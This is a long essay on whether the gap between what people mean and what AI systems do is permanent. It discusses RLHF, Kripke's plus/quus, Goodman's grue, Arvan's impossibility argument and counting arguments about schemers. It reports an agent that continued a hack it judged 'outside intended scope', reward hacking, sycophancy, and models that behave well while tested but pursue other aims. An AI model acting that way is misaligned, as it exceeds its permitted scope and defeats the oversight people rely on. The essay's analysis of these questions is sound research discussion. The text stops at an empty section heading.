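# Structural and contingent limits on AI alignment: can the gap between what people mean and what machines do be permanent?

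## What it would mean for the gap to be permanent

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people mean them to do. People convey what they mean through instructions, examples, ratings and written principles, but the systems sometimes do something else. The gap is the difference between what a person meant and what a system does. Hardly anyone disputes that a gap exists today, but people disagree about whether all of it could in principle close, or whether some of it must remain however large the systems grow and however much data they are given.

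Suppose a woman about to go on leave types "clear out my inbox" to an AI agent, a language model that can act in her email account. She means for it to answer what it can, file what it can't and delete the advertising. A week later the inbox is empty, and an unanswered letter from a hospital is among the deleted messages.

The problem may be her wording, since "clear out" can mean delete, file or answer, and she did not say which. A colleague would have guessed from the context, and the agent must also guess from whatever context it has.

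Or it may lie further back, in the specification, the explicit stand-in for people's wishes that the developer used in training. Suppose the developer paid people to rate finished jobs, and the raters saw an empty inbox and a cheerful report but never looked in the bin. Their ratings would then favour an empty inbox. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes a similar case. A programmer wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into the furniture, so he connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper, and the vacuum cleaner started driving backwards.

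Even when the specification is sound, the model may learn something else from it. If every unknown sender in the training examples happened to be an advertiser, then "delete advertising" and "delete mail from strangers" earn the same score, so the score can't determine which rule the model learns. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) named both kinds of gap. The outer alignment problem is the gap between what the programmers intend and the objective they specify, and the inner alignment problem is the gap between that objective and the one the trained system comes to pursue.

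The remaining place for a gap is the agent's action. The agent may have an accurate representation of what she wanted and delete the letter anyway, because its training favoured finishing jobs and deleting the letter finishes this one. This is a gap in motivation, where the model represents what the person meant but does something else. If the model does not represent what she meant, the gap is in understanding. Better data on how people use the phrase "clear out" would help only with a gap in understanding. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an apparent gap in motivation from a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. One of the AI agents that took part wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope", and then that it should continue.

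The worry is older than language models. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity and bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Wiener's warning was about machines that act too fast for people to interfere once they have started. People who use such a machine, he wrote, had better be sure that its purpose is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He was worried about a gap that nobody can repair in time. Such a gap could still be small, or easy to close in a slower machine.

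### How developers train a language model

In pretraining, the developer runs a neural network over an enormous body of text and adjusts the numbers inside it, called parameters, so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. The resulting model continues text well, but it is not yet an assistant, because text that contains a request may as easily continue with another request as with an answer.

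Preference training turns it into one, by adjusting the model with judgements of which outputs are better. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as the foundational technique of the current era, in use at all the leading labs. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break it into three steps. People first compare outputs of the model, usually in pairs, and mark the one they prefer. The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgements. It gives each output a number r, and the usual choice is to set

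P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so that equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of one point means about 73%. In the last step the developer adjusts the language model's policy, the rule by which it picks outputs, to maximise

average r − β × KL(new policy, old policy).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy's outputs have drifted from the old one's, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalised. A reward model scores every string of tokens, but only a tiny fraction of strings make sense to people. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that if training pushes too hard on the score alone, the model can end up producing nonsense that scores well. The penalty is there to prevent this. The reward model is a proxy, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of what people care about.

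One variation, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. Another, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, uses written principles. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises it, a model criticises and revises outputs in the light of a list of rules, and the developer trains on the results. A model can also replace the raters in choosing between answers. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the instruction that Anthropic's researchers used for this, which asks for the less harmful response, the one "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely give. People are still involved, because a person wrote that instruction and the judging model learned its sense of "polite" from human text.

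More recent training often bases reward on checks instead of opinions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, lists sources of reward that include correct answers in mathematics, tests that a program must pass, and proof checkers.

### What the system is supposed to match

All of these methods require a target for the system to match, and people have proposed several. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, and divides preferences into two kinds. In the inbox example, these targets soon differ.

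| Target | The agent does... | With the inbox, it might... |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what the person instructs it to do | delete everything |
| Expressed intentions | what she intends it to do | answer, file, and discard the advertising |
| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour reveals she prefers | leave the hospital's letter unopened, as she always does |
| Informed preferences | what she would want if she were rational and informed | put the letter at the top, because it holds a test result |
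| Interest or well-being | what is best for her, objectively speaking | press her to ring the hospital, though she would rather not |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it | also protect her colleagues' confidences when it replies for her |

The word "meant" most naturally refers to intentions. Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on the distance between instruction and intention, but he does not think the task ends there, because people can intend foolish or cruel things. For the question of permanence, the list is useful mainly because it helps us avoid mistaking an argument about one target for an argument about another. A proof that no system can satisfy everyone's values, for example, would not settle whether a system can do what one woman meant about her email.

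### Structural and contingent limits

A limit is contingent if the gap exists now but better models, data or methods could close it. It is structural if no amount of scale, data or training can close the gap while certain stated conditions hold. Every impossibility proof depends on such conditions, and the limit lasts only as long as they hold.

Casper and colleagues have an example small enough to check by hand. Raters compare two types of action. They always recognise type A as worth 1. They recognise type B as worth 10 in 40% of cases, and in the other 60% they overlook its merits and put it at 0. Set side by side, A wins 60% of the comparisons. A reward model that learns from those comparisons will rank A above B, and a million more comparisons will only confirm the ranking. Yet B is worth 4 on average even by the raters' own patchy reckoning, since 0.4 × 10 = 4. So long as the feedback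 consists of comparisons alone, from raters like these, more data will not remove the mistake. Let the same raters give numbers instead, and the averages put B ahead. (Numbers bring troubles of their own, because people calibrate them badly and differ more from one another.)

Here, "impossible" meant "impossible from comparisons". Claims in much of the literature on permanent gaps need to be qualified in the same way, and answering four questions helps considerably.

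### Four questions for any argument

A finite set of examples cannot represent every detail of an unlimited range of cases, so a trained model will probably differ from its target somewhere. This argument counts against exact agreement but does not by itself rule out close agreement, which is all most people need. For them, it matters whether the remaining error has a lower limit and how large it is. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, would stop discussing perfect alignment and ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up to achieve that. However, a close specification does not ensure close behaviour because, as Gabriel notes, a proxy can be almost right and still have an optimum that is disastrous by the true objective.

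A result may also apply only to the worst case. Großmann grants that the hardness theorems he relies on do not show that every restricted system is hard to verify. Other theorems concern an average that does not match the problems people face. The "no free lunch" theorems, which *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) covers, establish that all learning methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. For example, if there are two unseen yes-or-no questions and all four pairs of answers are equally likely, any pair of guesses gets one right on average. Real problems have more pattern than that, and next month's advertising looks much like this month's. Rare cases still add up, though, since an agent that goes badly wrong on one request in a million will do so about a thousand times in a billion requests.

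A system may be aligned even if no one can guarantee that it is, where a guarantee is a proof or certificate that the system will behave as required. Similarly, no general procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will eventually stop, yet plenty of programs do stop. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the impossibility theorems that rest on the limits of deduction deny 100% guarantees of security, which is a narrower claim than denying security. The lack of a guarantee is a serious matter for whoever has to decide whether to switch a system on, but it does not show that anything is wrong with the system.

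Finally, would the argument apply equally between two people? A human assistant could also have misread "clear out". *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people who design contracts, because both lose part of their goals in translating them into something they can implement. LaCroix starts from what economists call the principal-agent problem, which arises when one party acts on another's behalf, but identifies one difference. Human agents have values of their own, whereas a machine has only the objective that people program into it, which they cannot specify completely and correctly. This describes the vacuum cleaner better than it describes a model that has learned to delete mail from strangers, since nobody programmed that rule. If an argument applies equally between two people, it shows at most that machines share a limit people already live with.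 People deal with that limit by asking, correcting and complaining, but these all take time, and Wiener's condition was that the machine might leave people no time to intervene.

### Tractable and fundamental problems

Casper and colleagues made an early attempt to draw this kind of line for preference training. They described 23 problems with RLHF and labelled 13 tractable and 10 fundamental. The tractable ones include careless raters, unrepresentative raters, and raters who cannot see enough. In one experiment, people judged a robot hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like reaching for it. The survey counts this problem as tractable because developers can show raters everything the policy observes.

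The ten fundamental problems fall into rough pairs:

- People cannot judge work that is too difficult for them, and models can mislead them.
- Good feedback costs more than poor feedback, and rich feedback takes more effort than simple feedback.
- A reward function can hardly capture one person's shifting, context-dependent values, and a single one cannot represent a society that disagrees.
- The reward model can generalise wrongly from correct labels, and the policy can generalise wrongly from correct rewards.
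- Strong optimisation exploits the flaws of an imperfect proxy, and power is useful to an agent that is maximising reward.

Casper and colleagues call a problem "fundamental" if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. (They add that RLHF cannot fully solve such problems, but the word "not" is missing both times that sentence appears.) Because their definition is relative to RLHF, a fundamental problem in their sense can be contingent rather than structural. The only obstacle they attribute to alignment itself is disagreement within society.

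Casper and colleagues also don't apply one standard throughout. They classify wrong generalisation as fundamental because no finite sample can perfectly represent an infinite range of cases, but they classify raters' mistakes as tractable, although people will never stop making them. They therefore require exact agreement for generalisation while accepting close agreement for raters' mistakes. They concede that the distinction between fundamental and tractable problems is soft and that several of their cases are marginal.

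Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues repeat the sorting but object that it covers the technical side of training and omits what happens when people use the trained system. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) places the survey among "impossibility and no-go results" and cites it for the claim that misalignment can persist as models and datasets grow. The survey offers some support for this claim, since it notes that sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, can worsen with model size. But it proves no theorem of its own, and its test for "fundamental" concerns a change of method, not scale. Casper and colleagues recall in their online summary, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, that Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper that prototyped the method, called it a "basic solution" meant to clear the way for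 work on harder problems.

Developers have changed their methods since 2023, which provides a rough test of the sorting. DPO has no reward model, so it falls outside the survey's definition of RLHF. Yet *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that all the preference methods it covers still suffer from length hacking, in which a model gains by writing longer answers rather than better ones. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) adds that DPO and its relatives have trouble with inputs unlike their training data. So at least some of the flaws did not depend on a separate reward model.

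Attempts to help raters have had mixed results. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI critic outperformed individual people at evaluating outputs, but people working with the critic did no better than the critic alone. Debate between two models helped a judge only when the debaters knew something the judge did not. *Deep Learning for Physicists* still describes scalable oversight, or how people can reliably supervise a model more capable than themselves, as a problem.

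Training on checkable outcomes has gone furthest in avoiding the raters' limits because it doesn't use their ratings. Under the survey's definition, a fundamental problem requires a method that is no longer RLHF, and this is such a method. Its progress suggests that those particular limits were contingent in mathematics and programming. But it works only where outcomes can be checked. A proof checker can determine whether a proof is valid, but the developer of an email agent has no comparable test for whether the agent's owner wanted to keep a stranger's message.

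## The argument that finite examples never fix a meaning

Where outcomes can't be checked, a developer has to teach largely by example. An email agent, for instance, would learn from which messages people kept and which they deleted. Long before language models existed, philosophers argued that no finite number of examples can be enough, because any such set fits more than one rule. If the argument is sound and applies to machines, more data won't solve the problem, because the data will still be finite.

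### Plus and quus

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and Saul Kripke gave it its best-known form in a book of 1982. Suppose a girl has never added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some such limit, though most adults have a higher one.) Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic asks how she knows that this agrees with what she has always meant by "plus". Perhaps she meant "quus", which Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, define as Kripke did:

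x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, in all other cases

Every sum she has done fits both definitions. For example, the answer to 56 + 56 is 112 whichever she meant. But if she meant quus, she should answer 5 to the new sum.

The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125, but asks what made a speaker's word "plus" stand for addition. The speaker might reply that she had a general method in mind, which was to count out two heaps, push them together and count the total. But she also learned "count" from a finite number of cases, so the sceptic can ask whether she meant a variant of counting that gives different answers for heaps of 57 or more. Any further rule she offers consists of words that raise the same question.

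Kripke concluded that no fact about the girl alone settles what she meant. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) summarises his reading of Wittgenstein, in which the solution lies in public practice. Other people agree on how to continue, and they correct her when she continues differently.

If nothing fixes what a person meant, as Kripke's sceptic claims, then a machine cannot fall short of it. Anyone who borrows from Kripke to argue that machines must miss what people mean therefore needs some answer to the sceptic about human meaning.

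### Grue, and a count of the rival rules

Nelson Goodman's puzzle, from the 1950s, is about evidence rather than meaning. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before some date, say January 1, 2030, or if it is blue and no one examines it before then. Every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue, so the observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But the two hypotheses imply different colors for the emeralds that miners will dig up in 2031.

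Everyone expects emeralds to be green rather than blue, but it is hard to say why the evidence favours green. The date in the definition of "grue" does not settle the matter, because someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Goodman called this the new riddle of induction. *Five Philosophy Papers Everyone Should Read* quotes his description of it as the problem of telling projectible hypotheses, which past cases support applying to new ones, from those that are not projectible.

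Suppose the developer's examples leave out ten kinds of message, and the agent must either keep or delete each kind. A rule can give either answer for each kind, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules fit all the examples. One of them does what the owner wants with all ten kinds, and ten more are wrong about one kind, so only 11 of the 1,024, about 1%, make at most one mistake. An eleventh unseen kind would double the number of rules, and more examples of the kinds already covered would not rule out any of them.

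### Arvan's argument that alignment is impossible

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, combined these puzzles into an argument against the whole project of alignment. He published the full version in the journal *AI & Society* and a popular version, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (Arvan, 2025), in Scientific American. The argument has five steps.

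1. Large language models are so complex that researchers have to work out what they have learned mostly from observation, either of their outputs or of activity inside the network.
2. Researchers can only observe a finite number of cases, under conditions that have already occurred, whereas the conditions a model may meet are practically unlimited.
3. For every aligned function that fits the observations, infinitely many misaligned ones fit them too. Each behaves well up to some future condition and badly afterwards.
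4. These functions agree on everything observed so far, so no evidence that researchers could have in time will tell them apart.
5. Researchers can therefore never reliably infer that a model has learned an aligned function. And because the misaligned functions are so much more numerous, misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment.

The popular version of the argument compares "tell humans the truth" with a rule to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. That date has passed, but a later one would work as well. Arvan does not think a better goal would help, since a model could learn a misaligned reading of "what's best for humanity" that fits the same evidence. He also does not think examining the model's internals would help. Anthropic said it had mapped the mind of a model by isolating millions of concepts.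 Arvan replies that it had not, because researchers have observed each concept only in the conditions that have come up so far.

The fifth step contains two conclusions. The first is about what researchers can know, and therefore what they can guarantee. The second is that a gap probably exists, which requires an extra premise linking the number of rules to their probability.

Even the first conclusion depends on step 1, which describes the present state of a science. Nobody could test a processor's division circuit on every pair of numbers in a lifetime. After a faulty divider cost Intel $475 million in 1994, the company turned to mathematical proofs about its designs. Such a proof starts from the mechanism and covers inputs that nobody has tried. Language models are far harder to analyse than dividers, and perhaps always will be, but that would be a fact about language models, and Goodman's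 riddle doesn't establish it. Arvan could answer that a proof about a circuit still assumes that electrons will behave tomorrow as they did today. That is true, but if this assumption made a machine unreliable, it would make a pocket calculator unreliable too.

Some triggers for bad behaviour are also easier to test than others. Arvan calls the number of possible prompts uncountably large. It is finite, because a model reads a limited number of tokens from a limited vocabulary, but this barely weakens his argument. With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of a thousand tokens, far too many to test. A date could trigger bad behaviour only through the model's input or tools, because a language model has no clock of its own, so a tester can tell the model that the date has come. Power over humanity is much harder to fake. Arvan points out that no safety test has put a model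 in real control of critical infrastructure, and that researchers can only simulate this and hope the results carry over.

### Whether fitting the data makes a rule likely

Probability theory has an exact answer to what the evidence does in cases like these. For two rules A and B and some evidence E, Bayes' rule gives

P(A given E) / P(B given E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E given A) / P(E given B)].

If both rules predict the evidence perfectly, the last fraction is 1, and the odds between the aligned and misaligned rules don't change. Arvan is therefore right that the evidence doesn't count against the misaligned rule, but it doesn't favor that rule either.

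The infinite number of misaligned rules does not change this. Infinitely many rules cannot all have the same positive probability, because the probabilities would add up to more than 1, but they can have different probabilities that add up to a small total. For example, if the rule "behave well for one year, then badly" has a probability of 1 in 2,000, the same rule with two years has 1 in 4,000, with three years 1 in 8,000, and so on, the whole family adds up to 1 in 1,000. We cannot work out from Arvan's count whether the true total is one in a thousand or nine in ten, because the total depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the same data.

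Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, dispute the related argument that training will probably produce schemers, models that behave well in training in order to pursue other goals later, because there are more possible schemers than honest models. They reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. The number of functions that fit those problems has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions are useless on any other sum, yet networks trained on this task get new sums right.

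They also describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately rewarded networks for failing on data outside the training set. Those networks scored almost perfectly in training and no better than chance on the test. Ordinary training, starting from the same kind of network, reached 98.5% on the test. So ordinary training did not settle on the bad functions, even though they existed and were often close by.

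### The bias of neural networks towards simple rules

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, offer an explanation of why neural networks can generalize from finite examples even when many functions fit them. For target functions of seven yes-or-no inputs, they trained small networks on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations and tested them on the rest. About 18 billion billion functions (2⁶⁴) fit the training data, and a learner that picks one at random does no better on the test than flipping a coin. The networks did far better when the target function was simple, but they also did badly when it was very complex.

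Mingard and colleagues tested whether simplicity was the reason by varying the network's preference for simple functions. When they drew the network's starting parameters from a wider range, this preference weakened, and the network did markedly worse on simple targets.

Let K be the complexity of a function, roughly the length of its shortest description in bits, which Mingard and colleagues estimate with a compression method. The number of functions of complexity K grows as 2^K, while the probability that a network with random parameters computes any one of them falls roughly as 2^−K. The two effects cancel, so the few simple functions together get about as much of the probability as the many complex ones. A small change in the exponent upsets this balance. If the probability fell only as 2^−0.9K, functions of complexity 100 would together be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable as those of complexity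 0. In the network with the weaker bias, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as an average one, but this was not enough for it to generalise well.

"Plus" is shorter to describe than "plus, except that the answer is 5 from 57 onwards", so a learner biased towards simple rules will tend towards plus. But the number of alternatives still matters. An exception that takes 20 more bits to describe makes a rule about a million times less likely, but there may be about a million exceptions of that length, so together those rules could be about as likely as plus. Several replies under Belrose and Pope's essay argue along these lines, weighting each rule by its simplicity before counting. One commenter maintains that, with any reasonable weighting, the unwanted generalisations still vastly outweigh the wanted ones. Another asks why the argument doesn't then rule out image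 recognition, speech synthesis and assistants that follow instructions in languages absent from their instruction training, all of which exist. That question seems hard to answer for anyone who thinks the weighted count alone predicts failure.

The evidence for the simplicity bias has limits of its own. Mingard and colleagues studied small networks and two standard sets of images, and they suspect that models such as GPT-4 owe much of their progress to other biases that arise during training. A simple rule may also be the wrong one. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* warns that a simple solution to a hard problem is likely to rest on superficial features that hold in the training data and fail elsewhere. "Delete mail from strangers" is simpler than "delete advertising", and an agent with a taste for simplicity would learn it if the examples allowed. (Simplicity fares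 even worse at the task of inferring what people prefer from what they do.)

A discussion under the same essay describes an experiment with a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained to collect the coin learned to run to the right instead. Moving the coin to random places in a couple of per cent of the training episodes was enough to fix this. Astronomically many rules fitted the new data, but the agent learned the intended one. However, someone had to notice that the original examples didn't distinguish collecting the coin from running to the right.

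### Addition beyond the training range

Barman and colleagues turned Kripke's example into an experiment. They regard language models as a working version of the theory that use fixes meaning, since a model learns a word from the contexts in which people use it. From Kripke they infer that success on a benchmark doesn't establish that a model has learned the rule, because a benchmark only adds finitely many cases to the finite training data. They then looked at how models do as the cases continue.

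For the addition tests, they further trained small language models, with about 125 million to 7 billion parameters, on 50,000 sums with numbers up to a fixed length. They then tested the models on longer numbers and counted an answer as right only if every digit was correct. The table shows some of their results.

| Model and method | Longest numbers in training | Right within that length | Right with 1–2 more digits | Right with 3–4 more digits |
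|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M, plain text | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, plain text | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B, plain text | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, plain text | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with numerical features | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with digit columns marked | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

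The plus/quus problem does not quite predict this kind of collapse, although Barman and colleagues say it does. Kripke argues that the past sums fit both rules, which leaves open whether a given learner will go on with plus or with something else. The collapse shows how these small models tend to go on when they have only text to work from. The last two rows show that this tendency can change. Marking the digit columns supplied a way to line up the digits but no procedure for carrying, and accuracy on the longest numbers still rose from zero to about a third. This suggests that the limit is contingent rather than structural.

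Barman and colleagues reply that such methods add structure that was not in the examples, which agrees with their argument. They are right, but the reply narrows their claim. The claim is now that examples fix nothing for a learner with no inclinations of its own, and there are no such learners. Barman and colleagues also caution that a model may fail on longer numbers because it can't represent them properly rather than because it lacks the rule, and that the tests do not fully separate the two.

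### Tests with school mathematics

Their other experiments used ten open models as released, from SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. The main one used 214 pairs of problems to test whether a model could form a general rule from one problem and apply it to another. In one pair, a woman collects 16 eggs, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each, and the model has to produce the formula (a − b − c) × d. It then has to apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest at $17 each. The correct answer is $3,485.

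The Qwen3 models with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters did almost equally well when they solved the second problem directly (91.6% and 90.2%). When they had to work through their own formula, the larger scored 86.9% and the smaller 72.0%, a difference that mostly didn't show in their direct scores.

The scores dropped much further when the experimenters put thirteen-digit quantities into the same problems. The larger Qwen model fell to 43.5%. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, even though it wrote the correct formula for more than 85% of the original problems. But a control test suggests that the formula was not the difficulty. The larger Qwen model scored about the same, 45.3%, when it received the same list of quantities and solved the problems directly instead of using the formula. Exact arithmetic on thirteen-digit numbers is hard to do in a short written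 answer without a calculator, whatever rule one has in mind, and most people would fail it too.

In a smaller test of 190 addition and subtraction problems, Qwen3-8B gave the right number for 90.0% but the right formula for only 64.7%. Notation may explain part of the difference, because the scoring accepted only one form of each formula. With five worked examples in the prompt, some of the smallest models did better on formulas than on numbers.

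The most telling result for Kripke's question came from a test in which Barman and colleagues told the models the rule. They gave the models a procedure for adding column by column and asked them to write down every step. The larger Qwen model got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right but recorded the steps correctly for only 24 of those 90. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote a zero for every digit of the result, so its record led to 100,000. It then gave the correct answer, 96,460, which did not come from the steps it had written. In a geometry test with a similar result, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 gave the right yes-or-no answer to 57.4% of the problems but a sound derivation for only 17.6%.

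These figures do not set an upper limit on what AI can do. The ten models are older open models, and the experimenters switched off the mode in which the Qwen3 models reason at length before they answer. Barman and colleagues expect that tools or training on intermediate steps would extend the range. Their results support the narrower point that a correct answer is weak evidence about the rule that produced it. This also applies to their own tests, because a model that passed all of them would still have passed only a finite number.

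### Dispositions and learning in the limit

Some philosophers answer Kripke by saying that the girl meant plus because she was disposed to answer 125, whether or not anyone had ever asked. Kripke objected that people's dispositions include their mistakes. If her dispositions settled what she meant, whatever she was inclined to say would be right. Barman and colleagues add that nobody can tell from past cases whether someone is disposed to add or to "quadd".

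A language model makes it easier to separate these two objections. Its parameters fix how probable each output is for every input it can read, including inputs that nobody will ever type. There is therefore a fact about what the model would do with 68 + 57, even if no one knows it. Whether 125 is the correct answer depends on the people who use "+", not on the model's parameters. So Kripke's problem, about what makes an answer correct, concerns those people, while the developer's problem is not knowing what the model would do.

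Learning theory offers a different reply. A learner succeeds "in the limit" if it eventually settles on the right rule, though it may change its guess as examples arrive. For example, a learner can assume that all the numbers in an endless list are positive and drop that assumption at the first counterexample. It changes its mind at most once and ends up right either way. Barman and colleagues object that this assumes "positive" keeps the same meaning as the list grows, which is what the sceptic disputes.

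A more practical difficulty for an AI developer is that the learner never finds out that it has learned the right rule. Even if every number in the list so far has been positive, the next may be negative. With Arvan's rule about power, the developer would see no counterexample until the disaster happened.

### Correction by other people

On Kripke's account, the community holds the girl to plus. If she answers 5, her teacher corrects her. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) takes a similar view of language, in which people's models of the world converge because people interact, and rules describe regularities in what people do. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) concludes that a machine whose outputs merely match the pattern of addition does not follow the rule of addition, because following a rule means belonging to a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does.

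That may be right about the word "follow", but it doesn't establish a gap between what people mean and what machines do. A pocket calculator doesn't belong to a practice in this sense, yet its sums are correct. The owner of the inbox needs the agent to keep the hospital's letter, and it could do this without following a rule in Wittgenstein's sense.

Barman and colleagues think it matters more in practice that other people continually correct a speaker, whereas a model under test is only scored against a benchmark, a record of past judgements about fixed cases. This is a fair description of tests, but it is less true of models in use, because users complain and developers retrain the models. Such correction makes a model more like the girl with a teacher, but it works only if the teacher notices the mistake and people can still put it right afterwards.

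### Whether the argument proves too much

If finite evidence could never justify trust in a machine, it could never justify trust in a person either. A colleague who has managed a hundred inboxes without a mistake has behaved exactly like someone who plans to ruin the next one, but hardly anybody concludes that the colleague is probably a saboteur. People have more to go on than the colleague's record. They know that other people have brains and upbringings similar to their own, and that sabotage would get the colleague fired. They know less of this kind about a language model, which is a reason to be more cautious with it, but they can learn more.

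Arvan accepts the comparison. In the popular article he writes that people could get "adequately aligned" behaviour from AI only in the way they get it from one another, through police, armies and social practices that reward good conduct and deter bad. So people have always lived together without the reliable inference from tests to future behaviour that he calls impossible. But his remedy assumes that humans will be strong enough to enforce the rules.

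The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. Natural selection can't separate the two where nearly all the black dots are flies. Belrose and Pope answer that it doesn't need to, since the frog eats well either way. They argue that AI training likewise only has to produce systems that behave properly in the situations they are likely to meet. This standard is sensible for a frog that stays in its pond, but it wouldn't help one moved to a place where most of the black dots were pellets. People keep moving AI systems into new settings and giving them new powers.

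Arvan also gives an argument that doesn't depend on counting. An emerald doesn't change colour when a geologist looks at it, but a model that can tell when researchers are testing it, and that has aims they would not like, has a reason to behave well until the test is over. Its good behaviour under test would be weak evidence of good aims. One reply to Belrose and Pope makes the same point, arguing that if a model is capable enough, almost any goal is compatible with perfect marks in training, because giving the right answers is the best way to pursue it. Belrose and Pope put the chance that training would produce such a model at perhaps 0.1% or less. They base this on how networks are built and trained. For instance, they argue that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a scheming model would have to change its behaviour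 sharply at a subtle cue.

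## The argument that text alone cannot supply reference

The puzzles about plus and grue depend on the number of examples being finite, but the argument from reference would apply even to a learner with unlimited text. Reference is the relation between a word and what it stands for, such as between "Paris" and the city. On this view, a system that has learned only which words tend to occur together has no link from any word to any thing, so it could never mean by "hospital" what the owner of the inbox means. That would be a gap in understanding that more text would not close.

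### From the Chinese room to the octopus

The best-known precursor of this argument is a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980 and that *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (Havlík, 2023) retells. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a detailed manual in his own language. People pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters in the manual, follows its instructions to arrange other characters, and passes those out. A native speaker would think a fluent person had written the answers, but the man understands none of them.

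Searle's premises are that a computer program works on symbols by their form alone, that minds have thoughts about things, and that form alone is not enough to produce such thoughts. He concluded that running a program never amounts to understanding, however well the program performs. Havlík objects that Searle thought brains recognise faces without computing, and that neural networks have since learned to recognise them. This counts against some of Searle's beliefs about brains, but Searle assumed from the start that the man in the Chinese room gives perfect answers, so no feat by a network can refute his argument, and the argument gives no reason to expect mistakes from a machine.

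In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how a system's symbols could mean something in themselves, rather than only to the people who interpret them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) restates his example of someone who knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Looking up one string of characters leads only to other strings. Harnad accepts that people learn many words from other words, but only once they have connected enough words to direct experience. He proposed connecting a system's symbols to its sensory input. A machine with suitable senses could therefore escape Harnad's limit, whereas Searle states no condition for escaping his.

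Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in 2020. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) sets out the steps of the argument. Language models train only on form, the observable marks of language. Meaning is a relation between those marks and what speakers intend to communicate. That relation can't be learned from the marks alone, so a language model can't learn meaning.

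Bender and Koller illustrated this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages. It then cuts the cable and answers one speaker while posing as the other, though it has never seen anything on land. Bender and Koller predicted that it would fail if the speaker asked how to build a coconut catapult.

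Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller made a claim about behaviour, and it has not held up well. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to questions of the kind the octopus was supposed to fail. They therefore change the story so that the octopus's replies no longer go wrong and the castaways may never notice the switch. The octopus still seems to mean nothing by its messages.

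### Learning a language from assertions

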